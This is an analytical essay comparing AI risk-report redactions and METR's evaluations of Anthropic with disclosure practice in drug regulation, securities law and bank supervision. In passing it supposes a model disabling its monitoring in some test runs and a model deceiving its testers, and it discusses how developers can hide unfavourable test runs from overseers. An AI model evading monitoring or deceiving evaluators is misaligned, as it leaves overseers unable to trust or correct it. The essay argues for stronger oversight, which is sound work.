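Federal law could strengthen these rules or remove them. According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 30-day violation could thus cost $7.5 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

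An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would give the federal government much more access. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over requested materials, which could include training data and model weights. Those that refused could not deploy their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

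Existing law would already keep most such material from the public, whichever federal agency received it. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a company can rely on this exemption without showing that disclosure would cause it substantial harm. The Act also states that it does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. A federal regulator could therefore use the exemption to refuse a journalist's request for an unredacted report, but not a congressional committee's.

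The main threat to the rules in California and New York is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

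Congress could replace the state rules with a stronger duty to disclose. But if it overrode them without replacing them, developers could again choose whether to mark and explain redactions, and they would no longer have to keep the unredacted originals for five years.

Both states also allow for a milder kind of federal takeover, in which a developer can meet its duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy of each report. California has no such requirement, so its officials might have to get information about incidents from the federal government.

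## Medicines: regulators see the full data and rule on what stays secret

Medicines regulators have received unredacted reports from companies for decades, while the EU's AI Office has only just begun to receive them from AI developers. A company that wants to sell a new drug must submit its evidence to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The main documents are clinical study reports, which often run to thousands of pages. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) call them the most complete record of a trial's planning, execution and results in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*. The FDA usually receives the data on each patient as well and reruns the company's analysis, but the EMA has traditionally relied on the company's calculations.

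The regulator decides what to release to the public from its files. The company can argue for secrecy, and a court can review the decision. Until about 2010, regulators kept most study reports confidential, so doctors had to rely on what companies chose to publish in journals.

### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

Because the FDA had the complete record, researchers could later measure what the journals had left out. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, did this with colleagues for 12 antidepressants. A company seeking approval has to report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, so the agency's files included trials that nobody had published. Turner's team took the FDA reviewers' verdict on each of 74 trials, which had 12,564 patients in all, and searched for a matching journal article. *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants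 in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* gives the breakdown:

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Not positive | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. In fact, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* estimates that this discrepancy inflated the drugs' apparent effect by 32%.

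The 11 trials in the fourth column are perhaps the most troubling. Researchers normally choose a primary outcome in advance, the one measure they will judge the trial by. In these trials the drug failed on the primary outcome, but the article emphasised another result that was statistically significant. Turner's team could tell because the FDA's files recorded the original primary outcome.

This would have been hard to detect from the journals alone. One standard check is a funnel plot, which graphs each trial's result against its size. A lopsided plot suggests that small, unsuccessful trials are missing. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* drew these plots from the published data for the 12 drugs. None looked lopsided, although the results of 67% of the bupropion trials were missing.

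Even the FDA's public files had gaps. Irving Kirsch and colleagues requested the agency's reviews of six antidepressants for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*. The documents lacked the average improvement in nine trials, and in all nine the drug had not clearly worked better than the placebo.

The FDA saw the failed trials and still approved all 12 drugs in Turner's study. Those trials could easily have changed a doctor's decision, though, because someone choosing between a drug and talking therapy needs to know how large the benefit is, not only that there is one.

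*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had reported 47% of the negative trials in line with the FDA's verdict, up from 11% for the older drugs by the update's count, and the inflation of the average effect had halved. The improvement followed new rules that required companies to register trials publicly and report the results. The only six unpublished trials in the paper's list all lacked a registry number. Some of those six may have been older, so registration may not explain all of the improvement. Registration also didn't guarantee honest reporting, since two registered trials of desvenlafaxine were published with a more favourable result than the FDA had found.

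### The search for Roche's Tamiflu reports

Governments bought large stocks of Tamiflu, a flu drug from the Swiss company Roche, to prepare for a pandemic. They hoped it would shorten the illness and prevent complications such as pneumonia.

In 2006 the Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, concluded that Roche's flu drug Tamiflu reduced complications. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that the reviewers had relied on an earlier analysis of 10 company-sponsored trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. When the team updated its review in 2009, it asked Roche for the underlying data. Roche first declined and then sent a selection of files. No new trial had gone against the drug, but the team decided that its own 2006 evidence on complications "may be unreliable" because it could not check the analysis it had earlier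 accepted.

In 2012, Doshi and colleagues, who belonged to the team, reported that they still had not obtained the full reports from Roche. Roche released them the following year, and the team published a review based on the full reports in 2014. The review found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital.

Access to the full reports did not end the argument. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a later analysis with funding from Roche found that oseltamivir shortened symptoms by about a day in patients with laboratory-confirmed flu, but did not benefit patients who only seemed to have flu. Cochrane's figure covered both groups. Which figure is more useful depends on whether doctors test before they treat. This was a much better dispute than the one in 2009, because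 both sides had the evidence and outsiders could see why they disagreed.

Regulators had disagreed too. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* points out that the EMA told doctors that Tamiflu significantly reduced complications. The FDA required the American label to say that studies had not shown this. A regulator with privileged access can still be wrong, which is a good reason to let others check its work. The same article blames missing data for billions of euros wasted on stockpiles. That goes a little far, since governments buy a stockpile as insurance and may reasonably never use it, but they should have known how weak the evidence on complications was.

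### Rejection letters and press releases

When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it explains why in a complete response letter to the company. For a long time it kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients learned the reasons from the company.

In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues, who had access to the letters because they worked at the FDA, compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that the press releases mentioned 93 of the letters' 687 reasons for refusal, about 14%. That figure probably makes the companies look worse than they were, because the letters gave about 11 reasons each on average, some of them minor. But a demand for a new clinical trial can delay a drug for years, and according to the FDA, companies failed to disclose such demands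 about 40% of the time. Seven of the letters noted a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one of the press releases mentioned it.

Companies were even less open about refuse-to-file letters, which the FDA sends when it finds an application too deficient to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) examined 103 of these letters in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. Companies had disclosed only 16 of the letters and 5% of the FDA's reasons for refusal.

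### How the European Medicines Agency rules on redactions

In Europe the change began when the EMA refused researchers access to trial reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in 2010. Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU* notes that the EMA has since stopped treating trial data as commercially confidential. In 2014 the EMA adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes clinical reports without waiting for a request.

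The policy still protects commercially confidential information, defined as information that is not publicly available and whose disclosure "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. A company might lose sales if doctors read about a failed trial, but it would struggle to argue that its interest in keeping them ignorant is legitimate.

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) describes the procedure and its first year:

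1. The EMA contacts the company six months before it wants the documents.
2. The company sends the reports with its proposed redactions marked but still legible. It justifies each one in a table and declares that the reports are a true and complete copy of the originals.
3. The EMA checks the package. In the first year it sent back 14 of 54.
4. The EMA accepts or rejects each proposed redaction, and gives a reason for every rejection from a published list of five.
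5. The company makes only the redactions that the EMA accepted, and the EMA checks the result. It found 19 of the 54 final packages unsuitable, some because the company had not followed its decisions.
6. The EMA publishes the reports with the redactions labelled. A company that still objects can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to suspend publication in the meantime.

Companies proposed 454 redactions on commercial grounds that year, and the EMA accepted 24% of them. Those it accepted included 39 about the exact composition of a product, and others about laboratory methods or plans for future development. The EMA most often rejected a redaction because the company had not justified it well enough. In 172 cases, the information was already public. The accepted redactions affected 134 of about 1.3 million pages, or 0.01%.

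The 0.01% figure is a little misleading, for two reasons. Policy 0070 covers only the clinical part of a new drug application, not the manufacturing part, so most of the real trade secrets were never going to be published. The figure also leaves out redactions to protect patients' privacy, which removed far more. In half of the 54 cases, companies redacted every case narrative, the account of what happened to an individual patient, and in 11 they redacted adverse reactions throughout the reports. The EMA ruled strictly on trade secrets, but it only gave guidance on anonymisation and let companies choose the method, which left them much more freedom to remove evidence about side effects on privacy grounds.

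Companies can also protect confidential information by leaving it out of the study report. A senior official at the drug company Janssen advised others that this was the safest way, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*. It does little harm if the regulator gets the same information elsewhere in the application, but it makes the published reports less informative, with no redaction to mark what is missing.

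The procedure also takes a lot of staff time. The EMA missed its original deadline for publication, and it cut the programme back from 2018 because it had to leave London after Brexit, though it kept publishing reports on Covid-19 products. EMA's *Transparency on Clinical Data* records that companies proposed commercial redactions in 7 of 46 Covid-19 cases in 2022, and that the agency accepted some of these in only 3. When the agency relaunched the full policy in 2023, it told companies that it would not let them redact entire paragraphs or pages, as Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's policy on the proactive publication of clinical data* explains. The agency has still not started publishing data on individual patients, which was the planned second phase of the policy.

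### The PTC and MSD rulings

PTC Therapeutics and MSD each took the EMA to court over its decisions to release their reports. Both cases arose from requests under the EU's general law on access to documents, not from Policy 0070, but they settled how much a company has to prove. In the PTC case, an unnamed drug company had requested a clinical study report, as cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* describes. The MSD case concerned toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. The EMA had redacted some passages and wanted to release the rest, but the companies argued that the law should presume the entire reports confidential.

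In 2019 an Advocate General, who advises the court, sided with the companies on that presumption, but the judges did not. *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) explains that an agency may presume that a category of documents is confidential but never has to, because it can always examine the document itself.

A company that wants secrecy must therefore identify the passages and explain specifically how their release would harm it. A general claim that rivals might misuse the data is not enough. The company must also make its case before the agency decides. PTC had not told the EMA which passages were sensitive or why, and the court held that witness statements it produced afterwards were irrelevant. This deadline helps regulators by giving companies a strong reason to put their best arguments in the first justification table instead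 of saving them for a lawsuit.

### American practice and the rejection letters since 2025

The FDA sees at least as much data as the EMA but publishes different documents. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. After approving a drug, the FDA publishes its own reviewers' assessments, which Turner relied on, but it does not routinely publish the company's study reports. The EMA makes much of the underlying evidence public.

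In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, all for drugs that it had since approved. Most of them were already public in the approval files (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). In September the FDA also released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, with company names, and promised to publish new letters promptly, with trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details removed.

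The policy has been unstable since then. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* reports that the FDA stopped releasing letters in April 2026 after a law firm filed a petition on behalf of an unnamed drug company, confirmed the pause in July, and posted 14 more letters days later. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases seemed to have stopped again. But by 2 December the agency had posted two letters it had sent in November, to Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics.

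Summit had announced that the FDA wanted proof that its lung cancer drug helped patients live longer, and added that no approved treatment for the same patients had provided it. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, advises companies to write these announcements as if investors will soon read the FDA's letter. Companies may already be doing this. Analysts say in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* that companies' accounts now differ less from the agency's, although the article gives no count like Lurie's.

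### Industry's objections and the evidence of harm

Some of the industry's objections are legal. According to RAPS's *Expert*, Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. Before leaving office, the FDA's commissioner asked Congress to authorise the releases explicitly, which suggests the agency also saw some legal risk.

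Other objections concern procedure. Hogan Lovells wrote in 2025, in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*, that it knew of no company the FDA had asked to check the redactions. The 2026 petition asked for notice before publication. This seems fair, since the owner of a trade secret is the most likely person to recognise it, and the EMA consults companies without letting them decide. However, giving notice would delay publication. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019 and decided against publishing the letters, later said that the obstacle had been the staff time needed for redaction, never the industry's objections.

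Drug companies also fear that rivals will benefit from the published reports. In a 2017 EMA survey of its website's users, 62% of the 131 respondents came from the industry, and some said they used the reports to follow competitors. But it is hard to find a documented case of serious commercial damage. PTC and MSD had a strong incentive to describe such damage in court, but could not point to the passages that would cause it. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no harm occurs, because a company may never learn why a rival moved faster.

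Accidents have been few under Policy 0070. In the policy's first year, the EMA published one report with redactions that readers could see through, and took it down within 48 hours of publication after a member of the public noticed. Nobody reported that a patient had been identified. A worse breach came in 2020, when hackers broke into the EMA and stole confidential documents about Covid-19 vaccines, some of which later appeared online in altered form.

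### How far the comparison with AI holds

The requirement to justify each redaction separately is the part of the European procedure that would work best for AI. When Anthropic refused to give a parliamentary committee METR's full report on the speed of its research, it gave the same commercial reason for everything it had removed. The EMA would have asked for a reason for each passage and could have overruled the company where the reason was poor. It also publishes how often it rejects proposed redactions. If METR or a regulator published similar figures for AI developers, readers would know whether companies usually ask for more secrecy than they can justify.

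Omissions are much harder to find in AI testing than in drug trials. A drug company normally has to notify a regulator before it tests a new drug on people, so the regulator knows that a trial exists before anyone knows the result. The company also names its primary outcome in advance and writes up the trial in a standard format. An AI developer can run a test, change the prompts and run it again without telling anyone about the first run. Even an overseer with a right to every relevant result has no independent list of tests to check the results against. Developers could register their main tests for dangerous capabilities with a regulator before running them, though registering every informal experiment would be unworkable.

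Regulators also have less leverage over AI developers than over drug companies. A drug company hands over its files because it cannot sell the drug without approval, and an incomplete application can delay approval by years. AI developers can generally release a model without anyone's permission.

Leaks could also do a different kind of damage in AI than in medicine. If a rival learns from a published report how a drug company designed its trial, the company may lose money, but patents still protect the drug, and for some years other firms cannot rely on its trial data to get a copy approved. A training method has little comparable protection once it is public. It could also help someone build a more dangerous model, which could harm people who had no part in the decision to publish. The EMA's 0.01% is therefore the wrong target for public reports on AI, and a regulator might reasonably accept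 far more redactions in them.

Medicines regulators can publish so much partly because manufacturing details and clinical results are in separate parts of the application. AI developers tend to describe a training method and the resulting test score in the same paragraph, so a single redaction removes both. If they reported methods and results separately, they could publish most of the results and give the methods only to overseers.

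## Materiality and confidential supervision in securities and banking

The European Medicines Agency judges commercial redactions mainly by whether publication would harm the company. The test in American securities law is whether a reasonable investor would want the missing fact. Anthropic may soon have to apply that test to facts about itself. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company filed a draft for a public share offering in early June with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator.

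### The reasonable investor and the "total mix"

In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC Industries, arranged to take over the rest of TSC's business in exchange for National's securities. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued, arguing that the statement left out important facts. An appeals court agreed, and defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

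In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a definition of materiality that covered any fact a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The court reasoned that such a broad definition would lead managers afraid of lawsuits to bury shareholders in trivia. It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important, meaning that the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of information. The standard does not require proof that disclosure would have changed the vote.

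One omission shows how the total mix works. The statement didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did disclose that National owned 34% of TSC and that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees. Shareholders therefore already knew that National had a lot of influence, and the court wouldn't call the omission material without a trial. It added that leaving out the stake and the nominees would certainly have been misleading.

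The other omission was about price. The statement mentioned that TSC's bankers thought the deal fair, partly because shareholders would get a "substantial premium" over the market price. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy National's shares later. These were trading at $5.25, but the bankers had valued them at about $3.50, because the deal would create some 2.6 million more of them. A holder of TSC common stock could calculate three different premiums:

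| Value of a warrant | Date of the other prices | Premium on TSC common stock |
|---|---|---|
| $5.25 | 7 November | 22% |
| $3.50 | 7 November | 2% |
| $3.50 | 9 October, when the companies set the terms | 14% |

The shareholders saw the figures in the first row. The appeals court preferred those in the second row and thought the omission was plainly material. The companies defended the figures in the third row on the grounds that TSC's share price had risen after October, perhaps because of the deal itself. The Supreme Court left the question of materiality for trial. This seems right, and it shows that even a precise legal test may not settle whether a particular number is material.

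The court in *TSC* also wanted doubts resolved in favour of shareholders, because managers control what the statement contains. The same reasoning applies to a developer's risk report. Anthropic's test for a "significantly redacted" report resembles the *TSC* test but is harder to meet, because the redactions must also prevent readers from meaningfully assessing the conclusion.

### Probability and magnitude

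Some facts concern events that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation. Combustion Engineering began discussing a merger with Basic, a maker of heat-resistant materials, in September 1976. Basic denied the negotiations in three public statements in 1977 and 1978, then agreed in December 1978 to merge at $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold their stock in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks were immaterial until the companies had agreed on the price and structure of the deal.

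The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* rejected this bright line. It adopted the *TSC* standard for securities fraud generally and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. The court described this as a balance, which can be illustrated by multiplying the two. If a takeover would raise a $20 share to $46, a 2% chance of that $26 gain is worth $0.52 a share, which many investors would ignore. A 30% chance is worth $7.80, or 39% of the current share price.

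When the possible event is a catastrophe, its magnitude can make every detail look material under this test, so it helps to ask how much the withheld fact changes the probability. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that its model will help cause an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. A withheld test result that triples the chance adds 20 expected deaths, and an overseer would want to know it. A result that raises the chance by one hundredth of its previous value adds 0.1, and a report full of such results would contain the kind of trivia that worried the court in *TSC*.

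Evidence of rare events can be material without being statistically significant. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* describes a 2011 case against Matrixx, which sold a cold remedy that some users blamed for the loss of their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that users' reports were immaterial without a statistically significant increase in risk, and the Supreme Court disagreed.

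AI tests often use small samples, so a worrying result may not be statistically significant. Suppose a model disables its monitoring in two of forty runs, and its predecessor did so in none of forty. If the two bad runs were scattered at random among the eighty, both would fall on the same model about half the time, so the difference is far from significant. But an overseer would still want to read the two transcripts.

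### No safe percentage

Accountants long used a rule of thumb that an error below 5% was immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) considers a company whose errors overstate its profit by 4%. The SEC's staff accepted 5% as a starting point but said that no company could rely on it alone. (Staff bulletins aren't formal rules of the Commission.)

For example, a company might earn $50 million but report $52 million, a 4% overstatement. If analysts expected $51 million, the error hides that the company missed their forecast. The staff said a small error can be material if it does this, or if it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit, raises managers' pay or affects whether the company complies with a regulation.

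The last of these applies to Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because METR's figure of 1.97 was only 1.5% below the company's safety threshold.

The staff also warned against deliberately keeping an error just below a threshold. Managers who do this presumably believe that investors care about the number. A company also can't cancel one material error with another, for instance by overstating its costs as much as its revenue. Similarly, a system card that exaggerates a model's resistance to misuse in biology wouldn't become accurate by also exaggerating the model's cyber risks.

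In practice, managers often argue that errors well above 5% are immaterial too, and the SEC's staff usually defer to them. The bulletin quotes the American accounting standards board, which refused to set a formula because "materiality judgments can properly be made only by those who have all the facts". Those people include the auditor in the case of a company's accounts, but may be only the developer's staff and one evaluator in the case of a redacted risk report.

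### Silence and half-truths

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule that would limit the sulphur in most ships' fuel to 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was shrinking, and its share price fell 41%.

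An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC's main rule against misleading statements. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification. In a pure omission, the company says nothing, and the circumstances give its silence no special meaning. If Macquarie had said only that demand for its storage was strong, leaving out the sulphur rule might have made that a half-truth. An investor who sues over an omission under Rule 10b-5(b) must therefore identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

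By this distinction, OpenAI's failure to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 was close to pure silence. A redacted report is closer to a half-truth, because the developer has chosen to state a conclusion and some of the evidence for it. Readers will assume that the missing parts don't undermine the rest. Anthropic's public sentence about the factor of 2 also had the form of a half-truth, because it left out the doubt that Brinsa quotes from the private version.

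Marking a redaction makes it less misleading, but readers still can't tell from the mark that the missing passage is unfavourable. The label "intellectual property" is itself a half-truth if the passage contains both a training method and a bad test result.

Under the ruling, a company can reduce its risk of being sued by publishing less. Securities law partly corrects this with duties to speak. When a company registers shares for sale, investors can sue if its registration statement omits a material fact that the rules require. The SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules when a company stays silent. An AI law that punishes only misleading statements lacks these duties, so it also needs to list what developers must report.

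### Redacted contracts at the SEC

Companies listed in the United States must publicly file their important contracts, which often contain prices or technical details that rivals would like to see. Until 2019, a company that wanted to redact such details had to ask the SEC. It filed the redacted contract publicly, gave SEC staff the full text and explained why each redacted passage should stay confidential. The staff could object, and any approval lasted only a limited number of years.

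Since April 2019, companies have been able to redact most contracts they file with the SEC without asking it first. The redacted passage must be immaterial, and the rule originally also required that publishing it would probably cause competitive harm. After the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision on confidential commercial information, the SEC loosened the second condition to require only that the company treat the information as private or confidential. The company must mark each cut with brackets and state on the first page that it has made cuts. SEC staff can demand the original and an explanation of why the passage is immaterial, and can make the company refile the contract with fewer cuts.

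Researchers have found signs of over-redaction even when companies needed approval to redact. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su (2022) used unusually heavy short selling (betting that a share price will fall) as a sign that a company had undisclosed problems. Such companies asked for redactions more often, and those that did tended to have lower profits and more share price crashes afterwards. These findings suggest that some companies used redactions to hide bad news, but they don't show that the redacted passages contained it.

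Investors seem to demand a lower price when redactions leave them uncertain about a company. Audra Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson (2016), in *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering*, found that nearly 40% of companies redacted something when they first sold shares to the public, and that these companies had to sell at a larger discount than those that redacted nothing.

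It is harder to tell whether over-redaction has grown since 2019. The simpler procedure would likely lead to more redacted contracts even if every redaction were proper, and the SEC's staff now see the original only when they ask for it. The risk is fairly clear, though, because a company decides for itself what is immaterial, and the staff can tell little from the brackets about which contracts to check.

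The SEC's rule would be stricter than current practice if applied to AI, even though companies police their own redactions under it. Under the rule, a company can't redact a material passage from a contract merely because the passage is confidential. In 2025 METR judged two of Anthropic's redactions to be material but appropriate, a category the rule doesn't allow. Most of what Anthropic cut from METR's November assessment would also break the rule, since METR considered it the most informative evidence for its conclusions.

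The strict rule makes sense for investors, because a company that wants their money can reasonably accept some commercial harm. For AI developers, the rule would suit commercial secrets better than instructions for a weapon, which should stay out of a public report even if they are highly material.

### What auditors do when evidence is missing

An auditor gives an opinion on accounts that the company has written, and sometimes can't get the evidence to support them. The profession calls this a scope limitation and has standard responses to it. Suppose a company has $100 million of assets:

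- If the auditor can't inspect a warehouse that is supposed to hold $8 million of goods, the usual result is a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts *except for* the possible effects of that gap.
- If the auditor can't check $70 million of the assets, the gap could affect nearly everything in the accounts. The auditor then disclaims an opinion, which means declining to give one.

An auditor who has the evidence, and finds that the accounts are badly wrong throughout, gives an adverse opinion instead.

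These responses work because they have consequences. The SEC generally doesn't accept annual accounts with a disclaimer or scope qualification, so a listed company that keeps its auditor out of the warehouse can't meet its filing duties. The auditor must also get a signed statement from managers that they have handed over all the relevant records, and can't give a clean opinion if they refuse. METR's assurance checklist serves much the same purpose as that statement, but a developer that declined to answer it would face no comparable penalty.

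An auditor's qualification covers evidence that the auditor couldn't see, whereas METR's redaction summary statement covers evidence that METR saw but its readers can't. The note on scope and access that METR puts beside the statement is closer to an auditor's qualification. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues used their note to warn readers that the review was "relatively lightweight". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also tries to indicate where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions, which helps readers see which judgements they must take on trust.

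METR could copy two advantages of the auditor's approach. Auditors use standard categories, so an investor can compare opinions across companies without reading the fine print. They also sign a separate opinion for each company, whereas the summary statement in METR's spring pilot covered all four companies together, so readers couldn't fully tell whose evidence was thinner. Under an auditor's rules, METR would also have had to decide whether Anthropic's cancellation of the check on its computing power called for a formal qualification, instead of leaving readers to judge its importance.

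Auditors don't publish their working papers, so investors rarely see the evidence behind a clean opinion. But in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a sample of audits and reads those papers, and investors can sue an auditor who was careless or dishonest. No public body inspects METR's files in this way. Until one does, it would be reasonable to ask evaluators to publish more evidence.

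### Bank examiners and their secret findings

Bank supervisors have more access than auditors. They see almost everything at a bank but publish very little of it. At the largest American banks, resident examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work on the premises all year, and the Federal Reserve assigns its own teams to the large banking groups it supervises. Examiners can look into any of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They review loan files, board papers, internal audits and risk models.

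A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider may lose the right to withhold it from opponents in a lawsuit. Congress has provided that banks keep this right when they give the advice to a bank supervisor. A similar rule for AI companies would remove one of their better reasons for withholding frank internal memos from a regulator.

In return, the law keeps the examiners' ratings, reports and criticisms secret. Regulators call this confidential supervisory information and treat it as the agency's property. A bank may not publish its own rating without permission, even if the rating is good, and anyone who leaks one risks prosecution. The public normally hears about a problem only if it becomes serious enough for a formal enforcement order. Securities law still requires a listed bank to disclose material facts about its business, such as large losses, but the bank can't tell investors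 that examiners have criticised how it manages those losses.

### Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank.

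Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of the bank, along with many of the confidential documents. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2021 examiners had found serious weaknesses in its planning for sudden withdrawals, and in 2022 they had criticised its board and risk management and lowered its rating. Shareholders and depositors had not known about these problems, although the bank's managers and directors had.

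If the findings had been public in 2022, investors might have pressed managers to raise capital while it was still fairly easy. Companies with millions of dollars above the insurance limit might have gradually moved some of their money. Secrecy also protected the supervisors from criticism. The review concluded that they had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems, but outsiders had no way to notice this slowness beforehand.

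However, the most important financial evidence was already public. The bank's accounts for 2022 showed that bonds it meant to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, a gap nearly as large as its entire equity of about $16 billion. Most depositors either didn't notice or didn't act. They had much of the evidence but would also have benefited from the conclusion of the people best placed to interpret it, whereas METR's November assessment gave the public a conclusion without most of the evidence.

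The first of two main arguments for secrecy in bank supervision is that it encourages candour. Bankers will be more open with examiners if their admissions won't be published, and examiners will write more bluntly if they don't have to worry about how markets will react.

The second is the danger of a run. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million. It has $20 million in cash, and loans that are worth $85 million if it waits for repayment but only $60 million if it has to sell them this week. The bank is solvent, since its assets are worth $105 million if it can wait. But if everyone demands their money at once, it can raise only $80 million. A depositor who expects others to withdraw should therefore withdraw first, so publishing a minor criticism could start a run that destroys a sound bank.

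Developers may be more candid with overseers if what they disclose stays confidential, which is a good reason to keep some AI findings confidential, at least for a while. Bank supervisors also keep findings confidential because publishing a bank's weaknesses can start a run that makes them worse, but this argument applies poorly to AI. If the public learns that a model deceives its testers, the developer may lose customers, but the model doesn't become more deceptive. The closest parallel is an unrepaired security flaw, which needs to stay secret only until it is repaired. AI overseers therefore have less reason than bank supervisors to keep their conclusions from the public.

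### Whether METR is like a bank examiner

In the September essay that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside employees as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Anthropic repeated the comparison when it gave METR's team new access. The comparison works reasonably well for what the evaluators can see, but much less well in other respects.

| | American bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
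|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute, and the bank can't refuse | An agreement that Anthropic entered voluntarily |
| Powers | The agency can issue orders, impose fines and remove executives | METR can recommend changes and publish its conclusions |
| Funding | Compulsory fees or the central bank's own income | Donations, with free use of developers' models |
| Findings | Belong to the agency and stay secret | METR publishes them, and Anthropic may redact non-public facts |

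The most important difference between bank examiners and METR is that examiners have legal backing. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge gives METR no legal right of access. METR still has to worry about losing its access, as Gyges notes. A bank examiner doesn't, because a bank that refused to admit its examiners could lose its licence.

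Gyges overstates the examiners' powers when he writes that they "will send bank employees to prison". They can only refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. Those powers also achieve little if examiners don't use them, as the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank showed. A company preparing to sell shares might well fear a critical METR report more than a bank fears another confidential finding.

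Banks pay for much of their own supervision, but examiners are protected because a bank can't stop paying when it dislikes a finding. That protection has failed when banks could choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a notably lenient agency, got more than a tenth of its income from Washington Mutual, which in 2008 became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the agency two years later.

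METR takes no cash from developers, but Gyges traces $10 million of its funding to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He says the money came through a programme at RAND, a research institute. He suspects that it was always meant for METR but admits he can't prove this. An indirect link like this is weak evidence of influence over METR's conclusions, but a public agency with compulsory funding wouldn't have to explain such a link.

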